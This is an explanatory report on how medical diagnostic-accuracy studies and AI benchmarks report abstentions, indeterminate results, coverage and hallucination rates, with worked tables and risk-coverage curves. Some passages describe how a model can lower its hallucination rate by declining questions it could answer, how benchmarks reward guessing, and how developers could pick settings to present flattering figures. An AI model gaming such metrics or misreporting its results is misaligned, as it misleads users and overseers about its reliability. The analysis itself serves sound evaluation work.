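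STARD for Abstracts, a shorter checklist, includes the number of participants with and without the disease in the analysis, and the accuracy estimates. It doesn't include the number of indeterminate results or how many patients the researchers left out. For the CT scan for bladder cancer described earlier, an abstract could satisfy these items by reporting 138 patients with cancer, 498 without it, a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%, without mentioning that 111 other patients had inconclusive scans. This gap is serious because, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, some readers may make clinical decisions from the abstract alone.

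### Disclosing the rule and publishing the counts

Requiring researchers to disclose how they handled indeterminate results is a much weaker standard than requiring them to publish the full table. The bladder-scan figures show what a reader can work out at each level of disclosure, assuming the study has published its 2×2 table for the conclusive scans.

| What the study also publishes | Coverage | Overall correct rate | Sensitivity if inconclusive scans count as errors | Specificity if inconclusive scans count as errors |
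| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We left out inconclusive scans" | Unknown | Unknown | Anywhere up to 94% | Anywhere up to 100% |
| The same, plus their number (111) | 85% | 84% | Between 52% and 94% | Between 82% and 100% |
| The same, plus the split by disease (10 with cancer, 101 without) | 85% | 84% | 88% | 83% |

Item 15 requires only the sentence in the first row, which warns readers that the accuracy figures may be too favourable but doesn't let them correct those figures. With the total number of inconclusive scans, readers can calculate coverage and the overall correct rate. Sensitivity remains uncertain by more than 40 points, because anywhere from none to all of the 111 patients could in principle have had cancer. Readers can resolve this only if the report also splits the inconclusive scans by disease status, which takes two more numbers.

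The split also lets readers apply a different rule from the one the authors chose. Shinkins and colleagues see this as the purpose of good reporting, and they recommend much more than STARD requires. They want authors to publish the valid inconclusive results on their original scale, the number and causes of the invalid ones, and a breakdown of both by reference standard result. Authors who leave valid inconclusive results out of the main analysis should also publish accuracy figures that include them. For a test that gives a continuous reading, such as the level of a blood marker, they recommend plotting the raw values for people with and without the disease to show where the authors placed the cut-offs.

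For most AI benchmarks, which have a single accuracy figure, the number of abstentions is enough to recover the overall correct rate.

### What STARD-AI adds

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extended STARD to AI systems. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, which produced 18 new or modified items. Under these items, authors should describe their datasets, the AI system and how they evaluated it, and consider bias and fairness.

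The rule on indeterminate results did not change. Item 19 of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* repeats item 15 of the 2015 list word for word, and item 30 repeats the cross-tabulation item. None of the 40 numbered items mentions abstention, coverage or inputs that the software rejects. Some of them would still bring part of the problem to light if authors read them broadly:

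- Item 7 asks for the criteria by which researchers excluded data as well as participants. This should reveal whether they removed poor images before the software saw them, as in the laboratory test of Google's retinopathy system, where every image was gradable. It does not cover images that the software itself rejects.
- Item 15c asks for the cut-offs and result categories of the index test, and whether the researchers set them in advance. "Ungradable" is a result category, and a confidence threshold is arguably a cut-off. On that reading, authors would have to disclose a threshold that they chose after seeing the results.
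- Item 40b asks whether outputs are stored and open to audit. If the stored outputs include the answers a system withheld, an auditor could mark them.

An author could fully answer all three items without reporting the share of cases on which the system abstained. This omission matters more for AI than for most older tests because developers can often choose that share.

Researchers may disclose little when they complete item 19 of the checklist. In a preprint on an AI system that analyses sound, the researchers answered it by citing two paragraphs on data collection and labelling, which they also cited for the categories of the reference standard. They seem to have taken the item to be about unclear labels, not about cases the system might decline. The wording allows this reading because it covers "index test or reference standard results". The system may also never decline a case, but the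 checklist has no place to say so.

*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a review of checklists for medical AI, lists two further weaknesses of STARD-AI: the added items have made it long, which may put authors off, and it lacks detailed instructions for them. Such instructions would be an obvious place to explain what counts as an indeterminate output for an AI system.

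### Reviewers and regulators

While STARD applies to authors, QUADAS helps systematic reviewers judge the quality of the accuracy studies they include. The original 2003 version asked reviewers to check whether a study had reported its uninterpretable, indeterminate or intermediate results. Shinkins and colleagues cite an evaluation in which reviewers from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found this item hard to apply. They were unsure which tests it was relevant to, and their ratings differed.

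Reviewers using its successor, QUADAS-2 (2011), answer a simpler question, which is whether the analysis included all the patients. A "no" counts towards a high risk of bias. This is an improvement, because reviewers now mark a study down for excluding patients and not just for failing to report the exclusions. But a reviewer who can't tell whether a study left patients out answers "unclear", so a study that reports its exclusions can receive a worse rating than one that doesn't. The rating also doesn't correct the results, so a study with a high risk of bias can still enter a meta-analysis with its published sensitivity and specificity.

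The FDA is more specific about the calculation. Its 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests advises companies not to discard equivocal results, because doing so will probably bias the accuracy figures. It suggests publishing two sets of figures, one that counts the equivocal results as positive and one that counts them as negative. For the bladder scan, they would look like this:

| Inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
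| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 83% |
| Counted as negative | 88% | 99.8% |

Each row contains one flattering figure, but the two rows together also show the lower sensitivity and the lower specificity. These are 88% and 83%, the same figures an intention-to-diagnose analysis gives, so a reader gets the strict result without further calculation. However, the advice is not binding, and the FDA's later rules for retinal screening software, described earlier, don't mention the share of patients who get a result.

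### How many studies comply

Shinkins and colleagues made the largest count of compliance. They found 22 systematic reviews, published between 2005 and 2011, that had checked a total of 1,156 studies against STARD. Of these studies, 400 (35%) explicitly reported their indeterminate and missing results. The share ranged from 0 to 66% across reviews. Shinkins and colleagues suspect that part of this range reflects differences between reviewers, since few reviewers explained what they counted as compliance.

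Three later audits used the 2015 list. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* (Prager, Bowdridge and colleagues, 2020) examined studies of bedside ultrasound scans by emergency and intensive care doctors. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) compared studies from 2015 and 2019 in the journal *European Radiology*. *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* (Nassar, Levis and colleagues, 2022) examined studies of questionnaires that screen for depression. The table gives the share of studies that met each item.

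| Audit | Studies | Handling of indeterminate results | Flow diagram | Cross-tabulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prager and colleagues | 74 | 28% | 43% | 61% |
| Stahl and colleagues, 2015 | 42 | 17% | 21% | 10% |
| Stahl and colleagues, 2019 | 72 | 6% | 50% | 19% |
| Nassar and colleagues | 106 | 1% | 5% | 2% |

*European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017, so the two middle rows give a rough before-and-after comparison. The average study met 15.1 of 29 items in 2015 and 16.3 in 2019. Compliance with the item on indeterminate results fell from 7 of 42 studies to 4 of 72. So few studies complied that the fall could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

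The 1% in the bottom row is misleading. Nassar and colleagues rated the item "not applicable" for 103 of their 106 studies, presumably because a questionnaire score is always either above or below the cut-off. Of the other three studies, one met the item and two did not. A "not applicable" rating is neither a pass nor a fail, so auditors have to decide how to count it, as researchers do with an inconclusive scan.

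| Rule for the 103 "not applicable" ratings | Compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 1/106 = 1% |
| Leave them out | 1/3 = 33% |
| Count them as passes | 104/106 = 98% |

Prager and colleagues used the last of these rules, so their 28% includes any studies for which they judged the item irrelevant. The share of studies that described how they handled indeterminate results may be lower, so the 28% is not strictly comparable with the other figures in this section.

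Patients can still lack a result when indeterminate results are marked "not applicable", because people skip questions or fail to return questionnaires. Of the 106 depression studies, 81 (76%) did not adequately report how they had handled missing data. Only 5 had an adequate flow diagram, so readers of most of these studies can't tell how many people dropped out between enrolment and analysis.

STARD-AI is too recent for these audits to have covered it. The nearest evidence for AI comes from *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, which checked randomised trials in medicine against the CONSORT-AI checklist. Nearly all the reports stated the system's intended use, and 36.5% fully reported an analysis of its errors. Another item on the checklist was how researchers managed the quality of the input data, and none of the reports it applied to included this. Poor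 input is a common reason for medical software to decline a case, although the item does not cover abstention itself.

### Why compliance is low

*Reproducibility of the STARD checklist* tested whether reviewers agreed when they scored the same articles against the 2003 list. Overall agreement was good, but it was low for the items on indeterminate results, the cross-tabulation and the number of participants who had each test. Reviewers who scored the same articles twice also disagreed with their own earlier scores on these items. Differences in how individual reviewers read the items can't fully explain that inconsistency, so the study attributes it to the articles, which made it hard to find out what the researchers had done.

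A study that doesn't mention indeterminate results is particularly hard to score, because it may not have had any. Stahl and colleagues dropped the item on the reason for choosing the reference standard because they couldn't tell whether authors had omitted the reason or had no alternative to choose from. They kept the item on indeterminate results, which has the same problem, so some of the 90% of studies that failed it may have had nothing to report. Authors can easily avoid this ambiguity by writing "there were no indeterminate results", and Shinkins and colleagues counted studies as compliant only if their reporting was explicit.

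Ambiguity can't fully explain the incomplete reporting. Unreadable images are a well-known problem with CT scans of the heart, but only 26 of the 120 eligible studies Schütz found reported enough data to calculate accuracy both with and without them.

Item 15 asks for a description rather than numbers, which explains why readers so often lack the counts. It doesn't explain why authors ignore the item, since a description is easier to provide than a table and one sentence would do. A flow diagram takes much more work and consists largely of counts, but the share of studies in *European Radiology* with one rose from 21% to 50%. One possible reason is that an editor can see at a glance whether an article has a diagram, but has to read closely to notice that a sentence is missing. If so, a request for counts in a fixed place may be easier to enforce than a request for an explanation.

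Meta-analyses probably weaken the incentive further. Shinkins and colleagues point out that meta-analysts usually take only sensitivity and specificity from each study, so even a carefully reported test yield goes unused. Authors are therefore neither rewarded for publishing it nor penalized for leaving it out. This explanation is plausible, but none of the audits tested it. Improved reporting in fields where meta-analysts had begun to demand the full table would support it.

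The evidence on whether journals improve reporting by adopting STARD is more direct, though still weak. Prager and colleagues found that studies in journals that had adopted STARD met 20.5 of 30 items on average, compared with 18.6 in other journals. The difference may arise because better researchers publish in those journals, and only 5 of the 74 studies cited STARD in their methods. Bossuyt and colleagues estimated that studies met 1.4 more items on average after the 2003 list was published. *European Radiology* encouraged authors to use the list but never required it.

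Korevaar and colleagues, who maintain STARD, conclude from this record that a checklist is not enough to improve reporting. They propose templates with standard text for authors and ready-made requests that peer reviewers can send when something is missing. They cite a randomised trial in which a writing aid of this kind improved researchers' reports of clinical trials.

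## How do AI benchmarks and developers report abstentions today?

Most of the benchmarks that AI developers cite count an abstention as a wrong answer, so a model scores no better for abstaining than for giving a false answer. Some benchmarks also offer accuracy on answered questions as a measure, so developers can make the opposite error of leaving abstentions out. A low "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives false answers, can also hide low coverage, because a model that answers fewer questions has fewer chances to be wrong.

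### Nine benchmarks out of ten

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed how popular benchmarks score a model that says "I don't know". They started with four leaderboards, which are public rankings of models and together use ten different benchmarks. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own test.

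| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects | None |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | None |
| IFEval | Following precise writing instructions | None intended |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | Replies to real users' requests | Minimal |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | None |
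| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing reported faults in software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | None |

Even WildBench probably favours guessing. An AI grader marks each reply out of ten. It is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which would include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

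When an abstention counts as an error, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, even if the guess is very unlikely to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a guess is right one time in 365, which adds up over thousands of questions. Kalai and colleagues also tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. It reduced wrong answers in four leading models but also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who picks the version with the highest accuracy would reject it.

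The review covers ten influential benchmarks rather than a random sample, and the leaderboards date from mid-2025. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. HELM's full collection is much larger than its main leaderboard and includes some questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, whose newer small model abstains far more than its predecessor and would gain from a change in scoring. But the scoring rules are public, so anyone can check the count. Google and OpenAI have both published results on several of these benchmarks.

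More recent rankings look similar. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the nine tests in the firm's current index of model ability. Only one, AA-Omniscience, appears to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer, and the part of its score that does so makes up 5% of the index. Most of the other tests score whether the model completed a task or gave the right answer, so an honest "I can't do this" earns nothing.

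Humanity's Last Exam also publishes calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This is useful but doesn't replace a count of abstentions. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answers every question wrongly has a calibration error of zero if it states 0% confidence each time.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Some benchmarks separate abstentions from errors. SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. An AI grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or, if it gives no specific answer, not attempted. The three shares add up to 100%, so readers can use any two to calculate coverage, the overall correct rate and accuracy on answered questions, but measuring forced-answer accuracy requires another test.

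OpenAI published all three shares for two of its small models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini. The lower rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Better result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct (overall correct rate) | 22% | 24% | o4-mini |
| Incorrect (error rate) | 26% | 75% | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| Not attempted | 52% | 1% | |
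| Coverage | 48% | 99% | o4-mini |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 46% | 24% | GPT-5-thinking-mini |

A leaderboard that counts abstentions as errors would rank o4-mini first, by two points. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gives two more right answers but also 49 more wrong ones. Few users would want that trade unless they could easily check every answer.

Accuracy on answered questions has the opposite fault. It makes GPT-5-thinking-mini look almost twice as good as o4-mini, and readers of a claim of "46% accurate" would not know that the model had declined more than half of the questions. Both figures are correct, and a developer could promote either model by reporting the one that favours it.

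The comparison doesn't show whether o4-mini has learned more facts or only guesses more. Kalai and colleagues answered this by testing both models again, asking each question once in the usual way and once as an open rubric, which tells the model how errors and abstentions will be scored. Here the rubric gave credit only for correct answers, so the model should guess if unsure.

| | GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | o4-mini, usual prompt | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
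| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Incorrect | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 43% | 21% | 22% | 20% |

When both models guess, the newer one is slightly more accurate. The older model's lead under the usual prompt therefore came from answering questions that the newer one declined. Both differences in the top row are too large to be likely by chance.

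The columns where the models are told to guess approximate forced-answer accuracy, so they can also be used to judge the abstentions. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 98.5% of the questions instead of 36.8%, and the share of all questions it got right rose by about 6 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had declined, compared with 43% of those it had answered, so its abstentions were mostly justified. Leaving them out would overstate its forced-answer accuracy by about 22 points, and counting them as errors would understate it by about 6.

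Under the usual prompt, the newer model abstained on 63% of questions, compared with 52% in the figures OpenAI published earlier. Different settings may explain the gap between these two tests of nominally the same model, which is a reason to publish the settings along with the coverage.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is the best-known current test that separates errors from abstentions. The original version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer from memory, without web search, and are told that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

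An AI grader then gives each reply one of four grades. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

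The denominator is every question the model failed to get fully right, so the rate describes what a model does when it doesn't have the answer. A rate of 100% means that it always answers wrongly in that situation, and 0% means that it never does. The rate is useful, but it is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are false.

The results at the test's launch in November 2025 show how different the two can be. The last two columns and the rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the published figures. These calculations ignore partially correct answers, which would change the values slightly.

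| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, of all questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% is three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, but an answer from either model is about equally likely to be right. About 56% of GPT-5's answers were false, so a reader who took 81% to be that share would be far off. The models differ mainly in coverage, since GPT-5 answered nearly nine in ten questions and Haiku answered fewer than half.

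In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version with 3,000 questions, after removing those that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the lowest hallucination rates as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort (a setting for how long a model works on an answer).

The leaderboard also gives a net score for the top models, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. With net score *N* and hallucination rate *H*, both written as fractions, and ignoring partially correct answers, the share of questions a model got right is

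(*N* + *H*) ÷ (1 + *H*)

For Gemini 4 Carbon this is (0.54 + 0.11) ÷ 1.11, or about 59%. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, the leaderboard lists both the share correct (68%) and the net score, so the calculation can be done in reverse. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, are rougher because they combine its net score at maximum effort with its share correct (66%) at a slightly lower setting.

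| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 53% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 48 | 46 |
| Correct, of all questions | about 59% | about 66% | 68% |
| Incorrect, of all questions | about 5% | about 18% | about 22% |
| Coverage | about 63% | about 84% | about 90% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | about 93% | about 79% | about 76% |

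The model with the most correct answers has the highest hallucination rate of the three. Per hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Google could truthfully describe Gemini 4 Carbon as 93% accurate on this test, but readers would not know from that figure that the model declined more than a third of the questions.

Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate, at 4%, but it is not among the top three for net score, where third place is 46. At that hallucination rate, a net score of 46 or less means that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It therefore got a smaller share right than any of the three models in the table.

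### Why the rate can mislead on its own

The hallucination rate tends to penalise knowledge. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 40 | 80 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 50 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 10/60 = 17% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 80% | 89% |

Model Y gives twice as many right answers and no more wrong ones, but its hallucination rate is three times as high. The rate's denominator excludes right answers, so each error adds more to the rate when a model gets more questions right.

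A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly, for a rate of 40/40, or 100%. If it instead declines 10 of the questions it would have got right, the rate falls to 40/50, or 80%, even though the model makes just as many errors and is less useful. Its score on Artificial Analysis's overall index wouldn't change, because the index gives a 10% weight to accuracy and a 5% weight to one minus the hallucination rate. Together these would contribute 6 points before (10% of 60) and 6 points after (10% of 50, plus 5% of 20). The model's net score, however, would fall from 20 to 10.

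A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero. In September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It was not among the leaders on accuracy or on the combined score. It most likely abstained on nearly everything it didn't know, which for a model that size would be most of the test.

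Jackson and colleagues used the net score rather than the hallucination rate as their headline measure, and published accuracy alongside both. They also disclosed a weakness of the net score: a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36 models they tested.

The firm's commentary on new models also pairs the two figures. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort. It added that accuracy had risen by 4 points, and that for some other models a fall in the rate had come with a loss of accuracy. The rise in accuracy rules out the possibility that Astra simply declined many more questions that Sol got right. The commentary doesn't give coverage, so readers can't see how often Astra declines.

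### Refusals, empty replies and failed requests

None of these measures separates the reasons for an abstention. The AA-Omniscience grader labels refusals, "I don't know" replies, requests for more context and empty replies as "not attempted". Each one lowers the hallucination rate because it adds to the denominator without adding an error. An empty reply caused by a technical fault therefore improves a model's rate on this test, but it counts as an error on a benchmark that grades answers only as right or wrong.

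The grader also has a rule for replies that both abstain and guess. In one worked example, the model replies that it doesn't know who devised a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but under the instructions the reply counts as not attempted. This seems right, since the model didn't commit to an answer, but a different grader could easily mark the reply correct or incorrect.

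If a developer's servers return an error instead of an answer, Artificial Analysis repeats the request up to 30 times and has staff review any question that fails every time. It doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. If every available service for a model blocks a question, that may lower the model's score, though the firm says the effect is too small to matter.

Repeating a failed request is as reasonable as asking a patient for another urine sample, but it hides unreliability from customers whose own software may not try 30 times. Reporting how many first attempts failed would reveal this unreliability with little extra work.

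Other tests in the same index use stricter rules. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether models can carry out office tasks across several applications, a task that ends in an error scores zero. In GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, every model attempts 100 tasks five times and is always scored out of 500. A fixed denominator is the simplest way to keep missing answers from raising the score.

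Some leaderboard entries also combine two models. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists Anthropic's "Claude Fable 5" with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback". The label suggests that an older model answers when the newer one doesn't. If so, the accuracy and coverage are those of the pair, much as a screening programme's sensitivity depends on both the software and the specialist who takes the declined cases. The label discloses the second model, but readers would also need to know how many questions went to it.

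### What developers publish

The large developers have no common practice for reporting abstentions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the technical document released with the model, gave the three-way SimpleQA results used in the comparison above. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure, which the test's creators did not intend. Readers can calculate the other figures only from the full three-way split.

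OpenAI's practice has been inconsistent. When it launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its announcement included a hallucination rate from an internal test. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement page in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Later the same day | 2% | 9.4% |
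| By the evening of September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs, and that it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance. An engineer at Snorkel AI, which works on AI evaluation, told Fortune that such late changes are not unusual. He wanted companies to state what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

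Readers had no way to judge the revision. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and left out even the number of questions. If there were 500 questions, 4.2% and 2% would be 21 and 10 wrong answers, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. If there were 5,000, they would be 210 and 100, a difference too large for chance to explain. Without a figure for coverage, a rate that halves could also mean either fewer errors on the same questions or just more abstentions.

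Readers could also wrongly compare the announcement's 4.2% with the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model a few days later, because both are called hallucination rates. In its 2025 explanation of hallucinations, OpenAI used the term for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis instead divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. On the SimpleQA figures, o4-mini's rate would be 75% under OpenAI's definition and 99% under Artificial Analysis's.

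But the denominator explains only part of the gap. Astra's net score at maximum effort was at most 43 on the September leaderboard. Combined with the 51% rate, this implies that it answered at least about 19% of all questions wrong, still more than four times OpenAI's figure. The rest of the gap probably comes from harder questions, though the prompts may also have differed.

A note in the announcement also said that scores were "the maximum at any effort", so each figure could come from whichever setting gave the best result, and different figures could come from different settings. A developer following such a rule could take its accuracy from a setting in which the model answers nearly everything, and its hallucination rate from one in which it often abstains. Each figure would be true, but no customer could get both at once. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra. Readers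 could rule it out if OpenAI published the correct, incorrect and abstained shares from a single run.

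## Which measures show accuracy and coverage together?

A risk-coverage curve shows both, because it plots the error rate on answered questions at every level of coverage. Researchers who want a single number for ranking models often use the area under this curve, or a score that deducts points for wrong answers. Any such number depends on a judgement about how much worse an error is than an abstention, and changing that judgement can reverse the ranking.

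### When it pays to abstain

In 1957 C. K. Chow proposed that character-recognition machines should reject doubtful characters, and in 1970 he published a fuller analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states Chow's rule in terms of penalties. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and *e* for an abstention, where *e* is less than 1. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. The system should answer when that is less than *e*, that is, when *p* is greater than the threshold 1 − *e*, usually written *t*.

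For example, a law firm might estimate that a wrong answer costs it £1,000 and that passing a question to a lawyer costs £200. Then *e* is 0.2 and *t* is 80%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected cost of £300, which is more than £200, so the firm should pass the question to a lawyer.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, as a language model's always do to some degree. The rule also requires measuring the harm of an error and the burden of an abstention in the same unit, which is awkward when one is a missed cancer and the other is an hour of a specialist's time.

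Franc and colleagues describe two ways to decide which cases to answer without putting a number on the harm of an error. An operator can set the highest acceptable error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and make as few errors as possible. They prove that both lead to the same strategy as Chow's rule, which is to rank the cases by their chance of error and answer those below a cut-off. Only the cut-off differs. A confidence score that ranks answers well is therefore useful to every operator, however much harm an error would do.

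### A curve from ten questions

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) supplied definitions that researchers still use. A selective classifier combines a model that gives answers with a rule for choosing which answers to release. Risk is the error rate among the released answers, or 100% minus accuracy on answered questions. "Selective prediction" is the broader name for the same idea.

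Suppose a model answers ten questions, and the evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident. The first four are right, the fifth is wrong, the next two are right, and the last three are wrong. The evaluator accepts them one at a time by lowering the confidence threshold.

| Coverage | Answer just added | Errors so far | Error rate on answered questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
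| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Right | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | Right | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | Right | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | Right | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | Wrong | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | Right | 1 | 17% | 83% |
| 70% | Right | 1 | 14% | 86% |
| 80% | Wrong | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | Wrong | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 100% | Wrong | 4 | 40% | 60% |

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage. The same model is 100% accurate at 40% coverage, 86% accurate at 70% and 60% accurate at full coverage. The curve also shows that 50% coverage is a bad setting, because the model answers fewer questions than at 70% and is less accurate. Every additional answer beyond 70% coverage is wrong.

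The risk-coverage curve depends only on how the model's confidence ranks its answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, stress that this is different from calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that gave 60% confidence to all ten answers above would be perfectly calibrated, because six of them are right. But it would have no basis for choosing which answers to withhold, so its expected accuracy would stay at 60% at any coverage. A model could also rank every right answer above every wrong one while stating confidence levels far from its actual accuracy. Good calibration therefore can't replace a risk-coverage curve.

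### The area under the curve

The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, where a lower value is better. For *N* questions, Luo and colleagues calculate it as

area = (risk with 1 answer + risk with 2 answers + … + risk with *N* answers) ÷ *N*

For the ten questions, the area is 0.149. It would have been 0.113 if the model had ranked all six right answers first, and 0.40 on average with a random ranking. The one misplaced error, in fifth place, added 0.037.

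Franc and colleagues explain that the area is the error rate to expect if someone picks the coverage at random, with every level equally likely. Operators don't choose coverage this way. A customer service system that answered only 10% of questions would be useless to most companies, but this level counts as much towards the area as 90% does.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that the area also gives too much weight to a few confident errors. If the most confident answer is wrong, it raises the error rate at every level of coverage, and raises it most at low coverage, where there are few other answers to dilute it. With ten questions, that error adds 0.293 to the area, while an error in the least confident answer adds 0.01.

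The area can therefore be better for a model that is worse in other respects. For example, Model D might make two errors, in first and last place, while Model E makes three, in fourth, fifth and seventh place.

| | Model D | Model E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy at full coverage | 80% | 70% |
| Chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one | 50% | 48% |
| Error rate at 30% coverage | 33% | 0% |
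| Error rate at 40% coverage | 25% | 25% |
| Error rate at 70% coverage | 14% | 43% |
| Area under the curve | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Model D is more accurate and ranks its answers slightly better, but Model E has the lower area. Traub and colleagues found a real case of this with two methods for classifying small photographs. They also found that many of the photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so a few mistakes in the answer key can have a large effect on the area.

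Their alternative plots wrong answers as a share of all questions, rather than of answered questions, and takes the area under that curve. Model D then scores 0.11, which is better than Model E's 0.17. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six sets of images, switching from the old area to the new one changed the top three on five of them.

The new area is easier to interpret, but it still averages over every level of coverage, and no average can be used to decide which model is better for everyone. The two curves cross at 40% coverage, so Model E is better for someone who needs only the safest 30% of answers, and Model D is better for someone who needs at least half.

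In *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) found crossing curves when they compared five standard methods for classifying patients by gene activity. In one test on simulated data, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate and a random forest about 85% when neither could abstain. When each abstained on the half of the samples it was least certain about, the random forest was more accurate. A study that tested the methods only at full coverage would have favored the support vector machine, the less accurate choice for a laboratory willing to leave half its samples unclassified.

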